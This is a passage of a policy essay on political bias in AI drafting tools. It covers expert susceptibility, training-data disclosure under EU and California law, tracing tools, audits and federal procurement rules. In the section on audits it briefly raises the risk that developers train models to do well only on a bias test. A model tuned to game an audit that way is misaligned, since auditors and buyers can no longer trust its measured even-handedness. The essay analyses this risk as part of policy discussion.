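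Experts usually have objections ready. A housing economist who has read the research on rent control won't learn much from a paragraph about it, and judges often override risk scores, which suggests that experience makes people willing to disagree with software. But expertise doesn't prevent every kind of influence. In a 2006 experiment, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll secretly loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one. A plausible draft can probably affect a sentence too, since even an obviously irrelevant number did.

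Experts do not have firm views on everything in their field. A housing economist may have firm views on rent caps but none on how to define a household. Much official drafting consists of technical choices like this, on which the drafter has no opinion and which the public does not follow. The shift in the 2023 autocomplete experiment also occurred on a topic where entrenched views are less common.

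Professionals often argue for a position that someone else has assigned. Self-perception and dissonance theory both predict little change in the beliefs of a defence lawyer who writes that a client is innocent, because the job explains why the lawyer made the argument. Biased scanning predicts more change, and Greenwald's students did shift towards the positions they had been assigned.

A lawyer who represents landlords one week and tenants the next would search for arguments on both sides, so the effects might cancel out. A government lawyer who defends the same policy for years would not get that balance, with or without AI. An assigned position also determines only the conclusion of a text, so the official in the rent example could be ordered to recommend a 5% cap and still take the default rule from the chatbot's draft.

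Review by other people is probably the strongest protection, at least where the reviewers have opposing interests. A landlords' association that comments on a proposed rule will go through the definition of affordability closely, and so will the lawyer on the other side of a court case. An internal memo may never face an opponent. Its reviewers are colleagues who read it for errors, and a slanted definition isn't an error. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing it. If they notice independently, the chance that all three miss it is

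$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34$$

If the reviewers tend to overlook it for the same reason, such as because it is accurate and well written, the chance that they all miss it could be close to 70%, and adding a fourth reviewer would hardly help. The same would be true if the reviewers used the model that wrote the memo to summarise it.

Time pressure weakens all these protections. The Transportation Department wants to finish in 30 days a process that can take years, and ProPublica reports that it has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Even a rule writer with decades of experience can't protect a draft without time to read it. Faster drafting could strengthen the protections if agencies spent the saved time on checking, but settling for "good enough" doesn't suggest that they plan to.

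Official texts also last longer than social media posts. Drafters copy definitions from earlier laws because courts have already interpreted them, and cities borrow ordinances from one another. If ten cities copied the memo's definition of "affordable", they would all adopt a choice that one official may not have noticed, and reviewers would have less reason to question it as it became standard. Even if the original drafter's attitude shift faded within weeks, the ordinances would stay the same.

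## Whether transparent training data would reduce the influence

A slant can be hard to see in any one draft, so legislators and researchers have turned to the text that developers train their models on. Training-data transparency can mean four things. A company can publish a summary a few pages long, document where its data came from and how it filtered them, or release the data in full. A tracing tool can also link a model's output to passages in its training text. The laws now in force in the European Union and California require only a summary, which contains the least information about politics of the four.

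### Summaries under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, help researchers study a model's risks, and let companies that build products on a model check how diverse its data are, but the notice lists no purpose related to political balance.

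The summary has to cover both pre-training and post-training. The company reports the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges: under a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It names the large public datasets it used, describes private ones in general terms, and summarises which websites its own crawlers (programs that collect web pages) drew on most. It doesn't have to give the exact mix of sources. Pages that a chatbot fetches while answering a question are normally exempt, so the summary would not show a slant from search results.

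OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl. It sorts the websites that OpenAI's crawler visited into categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", but does not list news sites as a category. OpenAI discloses that earlier GPT models wrote some of the training text, which could pass a political lean from one model to the next, but does not disclose how much they wrote. The model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. If 5.4% of that text leaned left or right, the same share as among documents in the open pre-training corpora, at least 540 billion tokens would have a political lean, and readers of the summary could not tell which side they favoured.

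The Commission asks companies to list the domain names in the top 10% by amount of content collected, though its notice also describes the list as a summary in "narrative form", which leaves some room to argue that categories are enough. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. Most also failed to state which dated version of the Common Crawl archive they had used, and without the date nobody can sample the right pages.

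Even a complete list of domains would have gaps. Researchers could match it with ratings of news outlets, as Ceron and colleagues did for open corpora. But names in the template take the form "example.com", so all BlogSpot blogs would share one entry, and blog hosts are the largest sources of political documents in Dolma. Researchers also couldn't tell from a list without amounts whether the developer used a newspaper's articles once or ten times.

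Developers now publish more of the required summaries of training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five in January 2026. By early December the same project had found 80, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, and counted 46 models whose summaries seemed to be missing. The project gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, got an A and an A+. These grades reflect how well a summary serves people such as copyright holders, not how well anyone could predict a model's politics from it.

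Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines might get companies to publish the missing domain names, but they would not produce figures on political content, because the template has no field for them.

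### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The law lists 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data, but political content isn't one of them. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, so readers can't use it to compare two OpenAI models or their political leanings.

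Elon Musk's xAI sued to block California's AI training data disclosure law, arguing that it compels speech and would expose trade secrets. It also objected that the state was indirectly trying to influence its models' viewpoints by targeting their data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the judge found nothing in the statute suggesting that the state was trying to influence the models. The judge added that some people may choose models by "perceived political biases in training datasets", and that they are entitled to do so.

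That entitlement is of little use if the published categories contain no political information. The judge wrote that the litigation might yet show the "limited utility" of such summaries for consumers. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

Voluntary disclosure remains limited. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in the previous edition of May 2024, though the researchers had changed some of the criteria. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that the make-up of training data remained among the most opaque subjects in the index.

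### Documenting filters as well as sources

Orr's main complaint is that a list of contents doesn't explain why a developer chose them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers select pages. Research on other crawlers suggests that the selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions. Developers also tend to write their documentation afterwards and leave out the alternatives they considered.

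Good documentation of a filter can let outsiders test it even when the training data stay secret. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training data, but in 2020 it described the software that selected web pages for quality. The filter favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the description and, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. It tended to give higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas. Its scores for news sources did not correspond to their factual reliability.

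Educated urban areas in the United States tend to vote Democratic, so a quality filter that favors text from those areas could plausibly move a corpus to the left without anyone intending it. Outsiders can't reconstruct such a filter from a summary that mentions only "quality filtering", as OpenAI's does for GPT-6 Astra. They would need the examples used to train the filter, the threshold for keeping a page, and ideally the share of each source that was removed.

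### Open corpora and OLMoTrace

OLMo 3 is the most useful model for studying these questions because its developer, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data from every stage. Anyone who distrusts the published left-to-right ratios can draw a new sample and label it with a different classifier. A sample can give a precise estimate even when the corpus is very large. Ceron and colleagues labelled about 194,000 of RefinedWeb's documents and found 2.27 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, with a sampling interval of 2.17 to 2.38.

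Open post-training data may be even more informative, since these sets are small as well as lopsided. OLMo 3's main pre-training corpus is 4.05 terabytes, while its set of example responses is 3 gigabytes. In a sample of 144,927 of these examples, the classifiers labelled 3,812 as left- or right-leaning. At two minutes each, a person could read those 3,812 in about 127 hours and judge which ones really take a side, whereas nobody could read all the political text in a web crawl.

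The institute also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that it launched in April 2025 and later extended to OLMo 3. The tool looks for stretches of a response that also occur word for word in the training data. It discards any stretch that is merely part of a longer match, then keeps the most distinctive ones, those whose words would be least likely to occur together by chance. For a response of *L* tokens, the number it keeps is

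$$K = \lceil 0.05 \times L \rceil$$

so a memo of 400 tokens gets at most 20. For each stretch, the tool shows up to ten documents that contain it. All this takes a few seconds.

If a draft on housing contains the words "a ceiling on rents reduces the quantity and quality of housing", OLMoTrace could show the writer documents with the same sentence. Knowing whether they were economics textbooks or a landlords' campaign site would be useful. But a common political phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the ten that the tool displays may not be the ones that shaped the answer. The tool's developers warn that a match is not evidence that a document caused the output.

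A more basic problem is that writers can't trace an omission to the training data. If the memo never mentions tenants who would otherwise have to move, the writer has no phrase to look up. The same is true of the order of the options or the choice of a definition.

Other tracing methods do try to estimate causes. Influence functions approximate how much the probability of an output would change if a training document *z* counted for slightly more:

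$$\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇*L*(*z*) measures how the model's error on the document changes with its parameters *θ*, *H* measures the curvature of the training error, and ∇*f*(*θ*) measures how the log-probability of the output changes with the parameters. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was usually spread over many documents. Even an accurate trace of a political lean that runs through a whole corpus would probably return a very long list of documents.

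### From disclosure to a different draft

Disclosing training data can reduce political influence only if someone can predict a model's lean from the data, someone acts on the prediction, and the drafts or the writers' behaviour changes.

The high correlation between corpora and models suggests that a model's political lean can be predicted from its training data, but Pythia was an exception in the same study. It was trained on the Pile, which had the most left-leaning documents per right-leaning one of the four pre-training corpora. Yet Pythia had the least consistent left lean of the models and slightly supported restrictive migration policies, which the documents in the Pile tended to oppose. Pythia was a hard test of prediction because it is a base model that gave many invalid answers, but ranking the models by the ratios in their corpora would still have given the wrong order.

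The corpora are also similar, which makes disclosure less informative. If every large web corpus leans left, readers can guess that a new one does too without seeing its data. To benefit from disclosure, readers would have to learn something more specific from the data, such as the issues on which a model will lean most. That may be possible, because the open corpora differ in places. Documents in the Pile and RefinedWeb opposed free-market policies about twice as strongly as those in the data for OLMo 3.

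To test the value of disclosure, researchers could give some analysts a model's training data and others 200 of its drafts, then ask both groups to predict how the model will write about 20 new issues. If the analysts with the drafts did at least as well, the training data would add little to prediction, though the data could still have other uses.

Transparency is probably most likely to fail at the point where someone has to act on the information. The Commission checks whether a company has filled in the template correctly, and neither law penalises a company for a politically lopsided corpus. Pressure would have to come from journalists, customers and companies that build writing software on other companies' models. The software companies have the most leverage, since a maker of word processors can refuse to buy a model, but they would need to care more about its political lean than about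 its price and quality.

A developer that did want to respond would then have to choose a remedy. Nobody has shown what balancing the pre-training corpus does to a commercial-size model, and adjusting post-training is quicker. A rough calculation shows why the links between disclosure and drafts matter so much. Suppose disclosure exposes half of all political leans, developers act on 30% of those, and each response cuts the lean by 40%. The overall reduction is

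$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.06$$

or 6%. These numbers are invented, but with them even perfect disclosure would raise the reduction only to 12%.

### What disclosure can do that tests of outputs can't

Ceron and colleagues want developers to document their data so that others can attribute a model's behaviour to the right cause and monitor it. They also suggest that policymakers could require developers to explain specific choices in selecting pre-training data. They do not claim that publishing data would make models neutral. They doubt that neutrality is attainable, and point out that giving every opinion an equal chance would mean including apologies for Nazism.

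Tracing a political lean to its source matters because the right fix depends on the cause. If drafts about labour unions lean left because of a few thousand post-training examples, a developer can replace those examples, but doing so might achieve little if the lean comes from the web as a whole. An audit of outputs would give the same results in both cases.

Disclosure is also the best way to find propaganda. Waight and colleagues could count Chinese state media in CulturaX because the corpus is open, but for commercial models they had to infer its presence from how the models completed half-finished phrases. Tests of a model's output can find only what their designers think to ask about, while someone searching the data might find a network of fake news sites before anyone knew which topics it was pushing. That search requires the data, or at least a detailed list of sources, because a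 summary will not list propaganda sites as a separate category.

Companies reply that openness would harm their business. In its appeal, xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. Copyright deters disclosure even more. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and Orr observes that such lawsuits have favored companies that keep their data secret. Fully open corpora carry the same legal risk. The original Pile included Books3, a collection of pirated books that its host took down in 2023 after a complaint.

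Political composition is one of the easier things to disclose about training data without revealing the documents themselves. A developer could draw a random sample of 200,000 documents, label them with two or three different classifiers, and publish the counts for each side and issue, with separate figures for pre-training and post-training. Such a table would not let a rival rebuild the corpus or a publisher prove that it contained a particular book. The developer would have to let an outsider check the sampling and labels, because classifier errors can change the ratios considerably. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires anything like this.

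People don't agree on what a neutral mix of training data would be. That is a serious objection to rules that would dictate the mix, but a weaker objection to publishing it. A city can publish how many of its officials live in each district without deciding what the correct number is. Publication could still create pressure for a 50–50 split between left-leaning and right-leaning text, because that is the easiest target to explain. A developer might meet that target by adding poor right-leaning blogs or deleting good left-leaning journalism, which might make the model worse at arguing for either side.

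Testing a model's outputs is a better way to measure its political lean than examining its training data. A researcher can have the model write 1,000 drafts on an issue and estimate the share that favours one side, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at most. The drafts reflect the combined effects of pre-training, post-training and the company's hidden instructions, and the test works even if the company discloses nothing. The case for open data is that it could help explain the lean and reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

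### Telling the writer and informing an auditor

Information about a model's lean is more useful to an auditor than to a writer, because an auditor can compare hundreds of drafts and a writer usually sees one. Suppose that when a chatbot's memos on rent control take a side, they favour a cap 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 194$$

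one-sided memos, which software can collect in an afternoon. An official who received one a week would need almost four years.

Writers could in theory rely on someone else's audit if the software showed them the result. But general warnings didn't reduce the attitude shift in the autocomplete experiments, and a notice that AI exaggerates political opinions didn't make writers edit whole drafts more often. A notice about training data would be even less directly related to the text on the screen. Knowing that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by two to one in a web crawl wouldn't much help someone drafting a letter about parking charges.

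Experiments on AI labels suggest the same, although they tested readers rather than writers. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as colleges paying their athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The labels did not significantly change how much the messages shifted participants' opinions.

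People evidently didn't discount an argument just because a machine had made it. That may be reasonable, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it, and the label didn't indicate that the message was one-sided. A label reading "this draft omits the main arguments against the policy" might do more, because it would describe the draft itself and the writer could act on it at once. The researchers didn't test a label like this.

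An auditor's findings can also help people who never read them. If a developer corrects a lean after an audit, every later draft changes, including those of writers who ignore notices. So the failure of warnings does little to weaken the case for transparency for researchers and regulators, though it is a good reason not to count a published summary as protection for the public.

### Remedies that change the software

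Audits would do more for people who write with AI if they tested drafting, since a chatbot that answers questions evenly can still slant a speech. Buyers could require a test on the tasks their staff perform, repeated after each update. The results would help buyers choose between products and give developers a target. Developers might train their models to do well only on the test, so auditors would need to keep some prompts secret.

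Training for even-handedness changes the drafts themselves. Some evidence suggests it works on the companies' own tests, and readers saw less slant when researchers simply instructed models to be neutral. But a model that helps both sides equally may still lean when a user states no side, and the developer decides which disputes deserve balance. Customers may also dislike the result. When Röttger and colleagues used reranking to make drafts less extreme, writers chose those drafts less often.

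Designers could change when suggestions appear without changing the model. If suggestions appeared only on request instead of at every pause, people would have more time to form their own sentences, and those who wanted no help would see none. This could matter because opinions probably shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions. But asking for suggestions would be less convenient, and some of the people who most want help would ask at every pause anyway.

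Another design would offer suggestions from several sides. If one-sided suggestions influence writers by bringing only one side's arguments to mind, showing opposing suggestions together should largely cancel that effect. Daniel Buschek and colleagues (2021) had 156 people write emails with no suggestions or with one, three or six at a time. More suggestions gave people more ideas but slowed them down. Those suggestions didn't represent political sides, and nobody appears to have measured whether opposing ones prevent an attitude shift. Writers who have already decided what to argue may also find suggestions for the other side irritating. Showing both sides once, while the writer is planning, would be less intrusive.

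A choice of models, the remedy the judge in the California case had in mind, sounds like the simplest one and would reduce the worry that one company's lean could move millions of people in the same direction. But most audited models have similar leans, so switching often changes little. If the models did diverge, many people would presumably choose one that shares their politics, which would replace one common influence with several smaller ones. Employees mostly have to use whatever their employer has bought.

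### Federal purchasing rules in the United States

The US government has tried to influence language models through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which means models should put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

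The order relies partly on transparency, but of a different kind from the data laws. A vendor can comply by disclosing ideological judgments in its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Where practicable, agencies are to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Under December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office, agencies must write the principles into their contracts, and vendors must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report outputs that break the rules. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures.

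The rules are well aimed in that they address system prompts and evaluations, which are closer to the final draft than a pre-training corpus is. A vendor that could lose a contract also has a reason to act. The rules apply to drafting by officials too, whose text can bind everyone else. However, they prohibit only deliberate judgments. Political bias that comes from web text or annotators' preferences is unintended, so a vendor could comply fully and still sell a biased model.

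The main objection is that the rules let a government define neutrality. The order's chief example of a harmful ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it also lists critical race theory and systemic racism as objectionable concepts. It gives no comparable example from the right. A company that wants federal contracts could reasonably conclude that a left-leaning answer is riskier than a right-leaning one. Another administration could keep the wording and replace the examples. Because companies prefer to maintain one model for all customers, a rule for agencies could also affect the model everyone else uses.

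Supporters can answer that any customer may specify what it buys, and that civil servants should have tools that don't favour a party. This is fair for tools that officials use, but it would be more convincing if the government judged neutrality by a test that doesn't depend on who is in power. For example, an agency could request one memo for and one against each of 100 policies, have reviewers chosen by both parties rate the pairs without knowing the vendor, and publish the prompts afterwards. Someone would still have to choose the policies, but a slanted choice would be visible.

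### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes directly | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing training data | What researchers know about causes | Open corpora revealed a left skew and state propaganda | Drafts stay the same unless a developer acts |
| Audits of drafting tasks | What buyers and developers know about outputs | Audits find large differences between models | Results expire with each update |
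| Training for even-handedness | The model's drafts | Better scores on the companies' own tests | The company decides which views deserve balance |
| Suggestions on request or from several sides | What the writer sees while thinking | No direct test of attitude shifts | Less convenient |
| A choice of models | Which lean a writer meets | Most audited models lean the same way | People may choose the lean they already have |
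| Warnings and labels | What the writer knows | No clear reduction in influence | Too general to apply to a particular draft |
| Federal purchasing rules | What vendors offer agencies | Effect on drafts not established | The government defines neutrality |

Open data is most useful after an audit. A public agency that is choosing writing software could begin by auditing a few hundred drafts on the issues its staff handle, which costs little and requires no cooperation from the vendor. If the drafts on tenancy law favoured tenants, the agency would have a specific question about the training data. A seven-page summary would not be enough to answer it, but with fully open data, outsiders could remove the suspected sources, retrain a small model and see whether the lean disappears.
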